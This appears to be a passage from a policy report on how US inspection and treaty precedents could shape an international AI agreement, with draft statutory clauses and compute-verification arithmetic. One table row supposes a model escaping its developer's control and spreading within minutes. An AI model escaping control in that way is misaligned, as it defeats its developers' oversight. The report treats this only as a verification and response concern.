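The program eventually became routine. By January 2009, BIS had held a ceremony to mark its hundredth industry inspection. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page describes a handbook that companies can now use to prepare for a visit and a collection of lessons from earlier ones. BIS also advises other governments on setting up a national authority. Giving similar advice would be a cheap and useful job for an AI body, since most countries have no office that could carry out an agreement on frontier models.

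### The American exceptions

Congress and the Clinton administration also gave the United States exceptions that the treaty does not contain:

- The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security.
- Nobody may send a sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.
- Fewer chemicals and plants are subject to declaration and inspection.

The power to refuse inspections matters most for challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of cheating and asks the OPCW to visit any site, declared or not, at short notice. Under the treaty, the accused country cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's governing council can stop it.

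The ban on sending samples abroad weakens the evidence from an inspection. A foreign government that suspects the United States of cheating has little reason to trust an analysis done there. The Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that laboratory analysis helped UN inspectors prove that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into weapons, which Iraq had long denied.

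The best defense of the exceptions is that the treaty might have failed without them. It needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and it received 74, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which lists the ban on sending samples abroad among the 28 conditions the Senate attached. Tucker likewise describes the implementing law as part of a deal with Senate leaders. However, the Arms Control Association says the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all agreed earlier that the treaty's own safeguards were good enough.

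Russia and India took steps to copy the exceptions, according to Tucker, and by 2004 China and some American allies had threatened to do the same. If Iran refused an inspection on national security grounds, the United States would have little standing to object.

The treaty has produced results despite the exceptions. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries and confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of declared chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States publicly accused Iran of keeping a secret stockpile. It is unclear how much the US power to refuse inspections contributed to the lack of requests. Tucker suggests that the United States may also have wanted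 to protect its intelligence sources, or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return.

Syria's case shows the weakness of relying on declarations. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that Syria had destroyed everything it had declared, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if inspectors checked only declared data centers.

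### The nuclear Additional Protocol

The United States handled its next major inspection agreement in the opposite order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had long inspected declared nuclear material, but after the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear program. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, under which a country also reports related activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

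As a recognized nuclear weapons state, the United States did not have to accept any of this. It did so largely because countries such as Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons but have had large nuclear industries, did not want their companies to carry a burden that American competitors escaped. AI developers abroad would probably make the same complaint if an agreement exempted American ones.

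The United States signed its protocol in June 1998, but this time it put the law and industry rules in place before accepting the obligation.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| US signature | January 1993 | June 1998 |
| Senate approval | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Implementing statute | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| Executive order dividing the work | June 1999 | February 2008 |
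| Commerce rules for companies | December 1999 | October 2008 |
| Agreement takes effect for the United States | April 1997 | January 2009 |

This avoided a second period of breach but took more than ten years, which is too slow given how quickly AI changes. At MIRI's estimated rate of improvement, the computation needed for a given capability would halve about 16 times in that time, from 10^26 operations to about 1.5 × 10^21. Few people would expect that rate to hold for so long, but even eight halvings would make the original threshold useless.

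Several agencies share the work under the protocol. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers the companies it licenses, and Commerce covers most other private companies. The Energy and Defense departments are responsible for their own sites, and the State Department leads relations with the IAEA. Each company can therefore deal with an agency that already knows its business, but several agencies have to agree on what the United States will tell the IAEA.

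The protocol also has a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep the IAEA away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from related places and information. This resembles the president's power to refuse a chemical inspection, but the IAEA accepted the exclusion as part of the agreement, so the United States can use it without violating the agreement.

The exclusion was reasonable for a country that openly has nuclear weapons, because nobody expected the inspections to show that it had none. A similar exclusion would do far more damage to an AI agreement. The United States keeps most nuclear weapons work at government sites separate from civilian nuclear power, but a company can sell the same frontier AI model to the public and the military. If a military contract were enough to exclude a model, the agreement could exempt the most capable ones.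 A better exclusion would protect particular military uses and data while leaving the underlying model open to inspection.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

From 1961 to 1999, the United States had a separate agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), for making arms control agreements and judging whether other countries kept them. President Kennedy and Congress created it because the State Department had many other goals and the Pentagon had an interest in weapons. ACDA's director advised both the president and the secretary of state. The agency never had more than a few hundred employees.

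The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency achieved a lot for its size. Its officials helped lead the negotiation of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its director, Gerard Smith, headed the American delegation to the talks that produced the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. Later it helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and worked to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. It also reported regularly on whether other countries were complying with their agreements, as the State Department has continued to do.

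The agency's separate status protected it less than one might expect. After the 1972 agreements, critics in the Senate thought the negotiators had conceded too much, and the Nixon administration replaced much of the agency's senior staff and cut its budget. The agency had a single mission, and no domestic industry or group of voters depended on it.

After the Cold War ended, critics in the 1990s argued that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency duplicated offices in the State Department. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to abolish it. The Clinton administration agreed to merge it into the State Department in April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and many people saw the merger as one of the concessions made to secure that vote. The 1998 spending law that implemented the convention also reorganized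 the foreign affairs agencies. The agency closed on April 1, 1999, while the government was still working on its rules for chemical companies.

The merger made some sense, because a treaty office is of little use without the secretary of state's attention. But arms control specialists later complained that the State Department had lost expertise, since its career system rewards diplomats who move between subjects.

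ACDA is a weaker precedent for an AI regulator than the chemical program because it negotiated and assessed agreements but did not regulate private companies. It is a better precedent for a small permanent team of AI specialists within whichever department handles diplomacy. The team would have to report to Congress each year on other countries' compliance. A new cabinet department could also do this work, but ACDA's history suggests that separate status would not protect the department once the president and Senate leaders lost interest.

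### Aviation, where countries check each other's regulators

International aviation rules depend much less on foreign inspectors visiting companies than the chemical and nuclear agreements do. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognize each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if the issuing country's requirements meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets those standards.

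The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has an aviation law, a regulator with enough qualified inspectors, a working system for issuing certificates and a way to make airlines fix problems. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground planes.

Individual countries impose the penalties. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has made its own assessments of the regulators in countries whose airlines fly to the United States. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names. This gave Mexican airlines a good commercial reason to press their government for better regulation until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September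 2023.

Mutual recognition depends on each regulator doing its job, and the US regulator, the FAA, has failed badly at least once. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking, and other countries largely relied on its judgment. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again. The case raises a concern about bills that rely on private verifiers paid by AI developers. Foreign governments might accept the verifiers' certificates for a while, but one serious failure could lead them to insist on testing every American model themselves.

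### Certifying a country's AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. A new international organization would set minimum standards for how countries regulate civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would assess governments, which would remain responsible for their own companies. Member countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries.

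This approach has an advantage over the chemical one because the international organization could examine laws, budgets and past enforcement, and would not need to see model weights or employ hundreds of inspectors. Governments that would never let foreigners into their leading AI laboratories might therefore accept it. The link to trade would also give countries a reason to join and to keep their rules strong.

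The United States would have trouble getting certified today because an auditor following ICAO's order of questions would first ask to see the law. The government could offer only the voluntary Accord and a testing framework that it refuses to publish.

The trade penalty may be the weakest part of the plan. A Mexican airline's plane is easy to recognize at an American airport, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a machine part. Enforcement would also be hardest against the countries that matter most. Europe could probably manage without AI products from a small uncertified country, but if the United States or China failed its audit, other governments would have to cut their own companies off from some of the world's best models.

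Aviation can also tolerate more exceptions than AI can. If a country with a poor regulator stays out of the system, most of the danger falls on people who fly with its airlines. But a model developed in a single uncertified country could help someone cause a catastrophe anywhere. Certification would be a good way to raise ordinary standards, but an agreement on extreme AI risk would still need direct checks on the few places that can train the most dangerous models.

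### What an AI body would have to do

The most important difference between AI and all of these cases is that models are easy to copy. A company cannot move a chemical plant abroad in the 48 hours before an inspection, but an AI developer could send a complete copy of a model abroad in that time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes.

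Because AI models can be copied, a promise to destroy one is also harder to verify than a promise to destroy chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors can confirm that a ton of nerve agent no longer exists by watching a government burn it, but watching a developer delete a model would not show whether copies remain elsewhere. An AI agreement should therefore rely more on controlling training, which needs large numbers of chips in one or a few places, than on destroying finished models.

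Most of the older work would still have a counterpart under an AI agreement, though one office need not do all of it.

| Function | Existing example | Where the analogy fails for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Act as the country's point of contact** | The State Department receives OPCW notices and passes them on within six hours | A model that escapes its developer's control could spread within minutes, so the office would need technical staff on duty day and night |
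| **Collect declarations from companies** | BIS collects chemical production figures every year | Ten tons of a chemical are as dangerous now as in 1997, but the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling |
| **Get inspectors through the door** | BIS asks for consent, then seeks a warrant | A developer can move or delete evidence during the notice period, so the law should require it to preserve weights and records at once |
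| **Escort inspectors and protect secrets** | The host team accompanies inspectors while companies cover up unrelated information | The model itself may be the secret, so covering it up would defeat the inspection |
| **Confirm that a banned activity has stopped** | OPCW inspectors watch the destruction of weapons and production plants | Deleting one copy of a model does not show that no others exist |
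| **Protect military information** | The Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance | The public and the military may use the same model |
| **Judge other countries' regulators** | The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities | Regulators can learn from frequent minor aviation incidents, but a country's AI rules could look adequate until the first catastrophe |
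| **Submit to outside audits** | ICAO audits the FAA and its counterparts | Aviation regulators have decades of agreed standards, while testers still disagree about how to measure a model's dangers |
| **Report on other countries' compliance** | ACDA assessed whether governments were keeping arms control agreements | Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centers, but not what a data center is training |
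| **Help other countries set up their own offices** | BIS advises foreign governments on chemical declarations and national authorities | Many countries have a chemical industry to regulate, but few have a frontier AI developer, so most would need help mainly with tracking chips and reporting incidents |

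## Legal routes from a US statute to an international commitment

The United States can make a promise to another country in four legal forms. The form determines how many votes a president needs and how easily the next president can back out. The choice makes little difference to AI companies, because an agreement rarely binds them until Congress passes a statute. Much of the preparation for an AI agreement is therefore writing good domestic law, possibly before anyone knows what the agreement will contain.

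### Four forms of commitment

*International Agreements and U.S. Law* (Kirgis, 1997) explains that in international law, a "treaty" is any agreement between countries that they intend to have legal effect. US law reserves the word for agreements approved by two thirds of the senators present. An agreement that the president makes alone is just as binding under international law.

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so one party can rarely approve it alone. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, less than nine months after it was signed in 2010, but took more than four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests that President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

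Both houses of Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, although most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Nixon used this route for a 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles, which Congress approved about four months after he signed it. Congress can also authorize a class of agreements before anyone negotiates them. Under a 1961 law, a president needs either a treaty or approval from Congress to limit US forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. An agreement that restricted military AI would probably fall under that law.

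A president acting alone can move much faster. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists several recent agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine, for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers. The Supreme Court has let presidents settle financial claims against other countries this way, but it has said little about how far the power extends.

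The last form is a political commitment, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments can agree on one quickly and adjust it as the technology changes, but it has no legal force, so they can also ignore it.

A president can end even a treaty without a vote in Congress. President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge from members of Congress. President Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Congress has since barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though no court has ruled on such a restriction. A domestic statute is harder to abandon. If a president left an AI agreement, American developers would still have to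 obey the law implementing it until Congress repealed that law.

| Form | Time needed | Does it bind companies? | How it can end | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | Nine months to many years after signing | Rarely, without a statute | Usually by notice; presidents have given notice alone | The treaty itself, for a Senate vote |
| **Agreement approved by both houses** | Usually months; less if Congress authorized it in advance | Yes, if the statute imposes duties | The president may be able to give notice, but the statute remains | The text, for a vote or under conditions set earlier |
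| **Agreement by the president alone** | Days or months | Only through powers that existing statutes already give | A later president can usually withdraw under its terms | The text and its legal basis, in a monthly report |
| **Non-binding commitment** | Days or months | No | At any time | The text and its legal basis, but only for some commitments |

Approval by both houses of Congress looks like the best choice for an agreement on extreme AI risk. It needs fewer senators than a treaty, and the same vote can impose the agreement's duties on companies. A non-binding arrangement is enough for two governments that want to compare test methods.

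### What Congress gets to see

The Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to report international agreements to Congress since 1972, but the system worked badly for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*, researchers who sued for records found many unpublished agreements and others that officials had reported late.

Congress tightened the law in 2022, and the department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly report with the texts that officials finalized the month before and a detailed account of the legal authority for each. It must publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect. The requirement also covers a non-binding commitment if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing.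 In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee made such a request for the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department then submitted the diplomatic notes.

The law does not require the administration to report non-binding commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. This exemption matters for AI because the NSA already decides which models fall under the June executive order. If the NSA made a non-binding deal with a foreign counterpart to test models, the administration would not have to report it, even if a committee chair asked. It might have to report the same deal if CAISI made it. Congress could remove this difference by requiring reports on all international arrangements for testing frontier models, with a classified annex where necessary.

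Spoken promises are another gap. Officials must put binding oral agreements in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit rule for non-binding ones. Two presidents could promise each other at a summit to hold back a type of AI model without leaving a written record for Congress to review.

### Who may negotiate and sign

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) contains the State Department's rules for deciding whether a memorandum between CAISI and a foreign testing institute would bind the United States. The main criteria are whether both sides intend to be bound by international law, whether the subject is significant, and whether the promises are specific enough to enforce. Continuing technical cooperation, including exchanging information and pooling data, can be significant enough. A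 memorandum can be binding whatever its title, even if only one US agency signs it.

An agreement between CAISI and a foreign counterpart could bind the whole country if its terms were specific and both institutes meant it to be binding. A promise to hand over every test for biological weapons capability within ten days could qualify, but a promise to "cooperate on safe AI" would probably be too vague. CAISI would have to send the text to the State Department, whose lawyers decide whether it is a binding agreement, and consult the secretary of state before concluding it. The rules that require these steps do not give any agency the power to negotiate.

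Permission to negotiate or sign a binding agreement normally comes through the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The applicant writes a memorandum to the secretary of state, or to a senior official acting for the secretary, explaining what the agreement would do. The department's lawyers add an analysis of the legal authority for it. The secretary can allow talks but require the negotiators to get further approval before they sign. The secretary can also give blanket permission for a series of similar agreements. This would suit an oversight body, because it could use one standard text with a list of allies without asking for clearance each time.

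A technical body should not be able to commit the country on its own. Its staff can judge whether a foreign test is any good, but they may not know that a promise conflicts with a trade agreement, or that diplomats were saving the same concession for talks with China. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, failing to follow the reporting and consultation rules does not affect an agreement's legal validity, so an agency that skipped them could still have committed the country.

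### Why companies are not bound until Congress acts

Implementing legislation is a domestic statute that gives agencies the powers they need to fulfil an international agreement. Many treaties and executive agreements require it, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced in *Congressional Research* (Soto, 2015). In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to give certain Mexican prisoners a new hearing, but held that neither the treaties nor an order from President George W. Bush could force Texas to provide one.

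The same would be true of an AI developer. Suppose the president agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 operations without an outside test. An American company could still start an untested run without breaking any law, even though the run would put the United States in breach of the agreement.

Passing a statute before approving the international agreement can avoid the trouble that a late statute caused with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 2020, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are refrigerants that warm the climate. The Senate did not approve the matching international agreement until September 2022. By then, companies were already working under the domestic limits, so the United States could keep its commitment from the start.

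Timing is not enough, because courts may read an implementing law more narrowly than its words suggest. After learning that her husband had fathered a child with a friend of hers, Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on the friend's mailbox, car door and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend's only injury was a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act bans the use of any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the purpose is peaceful.

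All nine justices voted to overturn that conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress had not clearly said the chemical weapons act covered a local assault that Pennsylvania could prosecute itself. The act's language followed the treaty's, and the treaty's drafters had war and terrorism in mind.

An AI statute that copied a treaty's ban on, for example, "harmful use of advanced AI" would run the same risk. If prosecutors applied it to a student who used a chatbot to guess an ex-boyfriend's password, a judge would probably look for a reason to read the ban as not covering the case. A developer accused of something far more serious could then cite that narrow reading. Congress should therefore list the models, companies and acts that the law covers, and say explicitly where it intends to displace state law.

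The majority in *Bond* avoided deciding whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. A 1920 decision held that it can, but some of the *Bond* justices wanted to limit that decision. Frontier AI legislation mostly does not need to rely on the 1920 decision, because Congress can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce. The July FRONTIER text uses this existing power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition also appears to cover foreign companies that do business with Americans.

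### Nuclear cooperation agreements as a model

Congress has set terms for international agreements before negotiations begin. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States generally cannot export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until the two have signed a cooperation agreement. A 1978 law sets nine conditions for these agreements. For example, the partner must promise not to use American material for weapons or pass it on without permission. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its nuclear material, and the United States can demand its exports back if the partner tests a bomb.

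The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Energy Department, which must agree to the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its views, and the president must find that the agreement will not create an unreasonable risk to US security. The agreement then goes to Congress for two periods, one of 30 days and one of 60. If it meets all nine conditions, it can take effect afterward unless Congress passes a resolution against it. If the president has waived a condition, Congress must vote to approve the agreement before it can take effect.

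An agreement with the United Arab Emirates took about seven months from signature to entry into force in 2009. The 90-day period can take longer than 90 calendar days because the count stops during long recesses. India could not meet the conditions because it has nuclear weapons and does not open all its facilities to inspectors. The president therefore had to ask openly for an exception, which Congress allowed through a special law in 2006 before approving the agreement in 2008.

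The Congressional Research Service uses the term "report-and-wait" for laws that require disclosure to Congress before an agreement takes effect. One for AI might let the president share unreleased models or confidential test results with any country that meets these conditions:

- its developers must by law report large training runs;
- its officials face criminal penalties for leaking company secrets;
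- it may not pass American results to a third country without permission;
- it must share its own results, and delete American data if the agreement ends.

Under section 123, Congress gives up some control over timing. It can block an agreement that meets the conditions only if the president signs a resolution against it or two thirds of each house override a veto. That is a reasonable trade for sharing test results, where speed matters and the government can stop if something goes wrong. It would be less acceptable for an agreement that put new limits on American companies.

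Section 123 also depends on the United States having something to sell, and most of its conditions apply to the buyer. Britain or Japan might accept similar terms in return for early access to American models. China would probably reject them in an agreement to limit training, because that agreement would have to restrict both countries equally.

### Clauses to write in advance

Congress could add a short section to any of the current bills so that the oversight body can fulfil a later agreement without waiting for another statute. A first draft might read:

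> (a) The Secretary may give test results under this Act, including confidential business information, to a foreign agency that the President has named as a partner, if its law punishes unauthorized disclosure.
>
> (b) The Secretary may accept a partner's test in place of one that this Act requires, after finding that it is at least as rigorous.
>
> (c) The Secretary may by rule adopt a technical standard that the United States has agreed on with other countries, and may raise or lower a compute threshold for that purpose, but not below 10^25 operations.
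>
> (d) A developer shall admit inspectors under an international agreement when federal officials accompany them and either the developer has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. On receiving notice, it shall preserve all relevant models and records.
>
> (e) The Secretary may tighten a limit under this Act, within the range that this Act sets, after finding that named countries have adopted an equivalent limit. The Secretary shall relax it within 90 days of finding that they have abandoned theirs.

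Clause (a) is the most urgent. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets unless a law authorizes it, so a cautious official will refuse to share a test report even with a close ally. Congress solved a similar problem in 2006 by letting the Federal Trade Commission give confidential files to foreign fraud investigation agencies that promise to protect them. The clause would also help settle whether the administration's unpublished framework prevents the sharing of models with other governments, a question Conner raised. To settle it fully, Congress should add that no agreement between a developer and a federal agency may forbid the developer to work with a named partner.

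Clause (b) has a precedent at the FDA, which Congress allowed in 2012 to recognize foreign inspections of drug factories. The FDA then assessed the regulators in each European Union country, finishing in 2019 for human medicines. Assessing a partner takes time, so an AI oversight body should start before it needs the results. Clause (b) covers only the test, so American officials would still decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

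Clause (c) includes the words "by rule" because of a 2006 court case. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had agreed on how much of a pesticide called methyl bromide each could still use. An environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more than the agreement permitted. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that decisions the countries made after the treaty itself were not law American courts could enforce, partly because Congress might not be able to hand lawmaking power to an international body. The problem largely disappears if an American agency first proposes the standard, takes comments and adopts it as a regulation.

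Clause (d) adapts the inspection procedure for chemical plants and includes a duty to preserve evidence, which would be necessary for AI. It should apply only to inspections that a binding agreement provides for, so that a president could not open a company's laboratory to foreign officials as an informal favor.

Clause (e) would make a mutual slowdown possible. Suppose Congress let the body cap the yearly growth of a developer's largest training run at a multiple between two and five, and three countries agreed on a cap of three. A developer whose largest run so far used 10^27 operations could use 3 × 10^27 the next year and 9 × 10^27 the year after. If one country dropped out, the secretary could raise the American cap to five. The closest precedent is a trade law from 1934, which let the president cut tariffs by up to half in return for cuts abroad. By 1945 the government had used it to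 make 32 agreements with 27 countries, without asking Congress to vote on each one.

### What the current bills provide

The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act has a few international elements. Large developers would have to explain how their safety plans incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" to reducing risk. The definition of an independent verification organization does not require it to be American, so a foreign testing firm might be able to apply for a license.

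Other parts of the bill would hinder an agreement. It requires the Commerce Department to write rules that include secure procedures for sending reports to state attorneys general, but none for sending them to other governments. Because the bill does not let officials lower the compute threshold, the United States could not use it to carry out an agreement on a lower one. Even an increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which another country might see as an exemption for the American military.

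The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, puts more emphasis on diplomacy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces its section on CAISI to an older bipartisan bill, under which the center's director would oversee assessments of AI systems in the United States and in competing countries. According to the Cato Institute, CAISI would take part in talks on international standards and would have to tell Congress about gaps in its legal authority. Those gaps could include any that would prevent it from keeping a promise to another country.

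CAISI could therefore attend meetings and study foreign models, but Cato's long review of the draft mentions no power for it to share a developer's confidential results with an ally, accept a foreign test or host inspectors.

Available descriptions of the newest proposals contain less about international commitments. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act in some detail but describe no provision on foreign governments in any of them. When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI outline, Beyer called it a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world", but the announcement did not mention international agreements. Targeted News Service reported that the discussion draft followed on December 2. SAFE AI would still let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which is the domestic power that an agreement on pace would need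 most. The sponsors could add a version of clause (e) to tie that power to other countries' behavior.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the July statement in which AI company employees asked for an international effort on pacing. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. That information would help negotiators decide what to limit. Of the proposals to create a new regulator, the Sanders–Casar bill has the clearest instruction to seek agreements, though its sponsors want those agreements to ban superintelligence.

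### The objection that foreigners would set American policy

Opponents can argue that clauses like these would let other countries decide what American companies may build. A standard might come out of talks that included China but not American start-ups. A president could also get around Congress by agreeing abroad to a limit that the House had refused to pass, then telling the agency to adopt it as an international obligation. Once the United States had committed to a standard, officials would feel pressure to adopt it even if the public comments showed that it was a bad one.

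The clauses address most of this by leaving the decisions to American officials and judges. The secretary would have to make a finding before accepting a foreign test or tightening a limit, and would normally have to take public comments before adopting a standard. A developer could generally challenge any of these steps in court. Congress sets the range within which limits can move, so the compute threshold could not fall below 10^25 operations without a new law, whatever the president had promised a foreign government. Congress could also require the waiting period from section 123 before any agreed limit took effect, and have the reciprocity clause expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. An expiry date would make the promise less valuable to other countries, so it should apply to new agreements and not to those already in force.

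The worry about pressure is harder to dismiss, because a promise is of little use if it creates no pressure to keep it. The United States would give up some freedom in exchange for limits on foreign developers that it cannot impose alone. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the other side offers and how well Americans can verify that it complies. Without such clauses, the president could still make the promise, but the agency might be unable to carry it out.

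## How the body could prove compliance and check other countries

A promise to limit AI training is worth little to another government that cannot check it. An oversight body would hold much of the relevant information, such as who owns the chips, how much computation each training run used and how the finished model performed in tests. But American officials would have collected these records from American companies, and a Chinese official has no reason to trust either. The records become useful evidence when the other side can compare them with something it trusts, such as a power meter that both countries have examined or the sales records of a chip factory in Taiwan.

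*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A country has to show that its declared computing is what the country says it is, and that it is not doing any large-scale computing in secret. A domestic regulator can help a great deal with the first task but much less with the second, since a government that intends to cheat will keep the secret site out of its own regulator's records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those that work from outside the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on special rules for AI hardware.

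### How many chips a large run needs

Most proposals focus on chips because a large training run needs thousands of them for months. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in real training runs chips might average 40% of their maximum. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Divided among 30,000 chips, that is about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

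Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. The same run would take 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 43 days on 30,000 chips. A developer could finish it in 96 days with only about 13,300 chips. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser whenever a manufacturer releases a faster one, so an agreement should limit total computing capacity, which researchers often express in H100-equivalents.

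The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to complete two training runs at 40% use. The power figures assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 2.9 days |
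| 30,000 | 30 MW | 96 days | 23 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |

Suppose a country promised to keep no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents at any unmonitored site. Inspectors who found 30,000 in an undeclared building would have proved a violation without knowing what the chips were doing. But inspectors could not tell from a chip count whether 30,000 declared chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Counting chips would also miss a training run split among many small sites, or a short period of extra training that made an existing model more dangerous.

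### Registers of chips and data centers

A register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Governments could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data center.

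Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days. But they would need about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips is a more realistic worry.

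A country could evade the register by diverting chips in transit or by declaring working chips broken. The register could also miss large sites if its threshold is too high. The December 2024 Senate bill would have required reports only from data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, or 100,000 H100s. The 30,000-chip site in the example above would have been exempt, even though it could reach the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations in just over three months. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start regulating at 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 H100s. This is a better starting point for an agreement, because a site just below it would need almost eight years to reach the same training threshold.

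### Reports of large training runs

A developer can report when and where a run took place, how many chips it used and how many operations it performed, but so far governments have mostly had to trust these reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States under President Biden's 2023 order, and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check.

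Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they do not cover a developer's own data centers. Ansari also cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. It did so under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

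The regulator can also compare a developer's report with the site's computing capacity. Suppose a developer with 30,000 H100s reports a run of 6 × 10^25 operations over 96 days. At 40% use, the site could have performed 10^26, so the developer has to account for the other 4 × 10^25. It might say the chips were idle part of the time, which power records would help to check. But the estimate of average use has to be very precise, because if inspectors could establish only that it was between 35% and 40%, they could miss a hidden run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

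### Inspections

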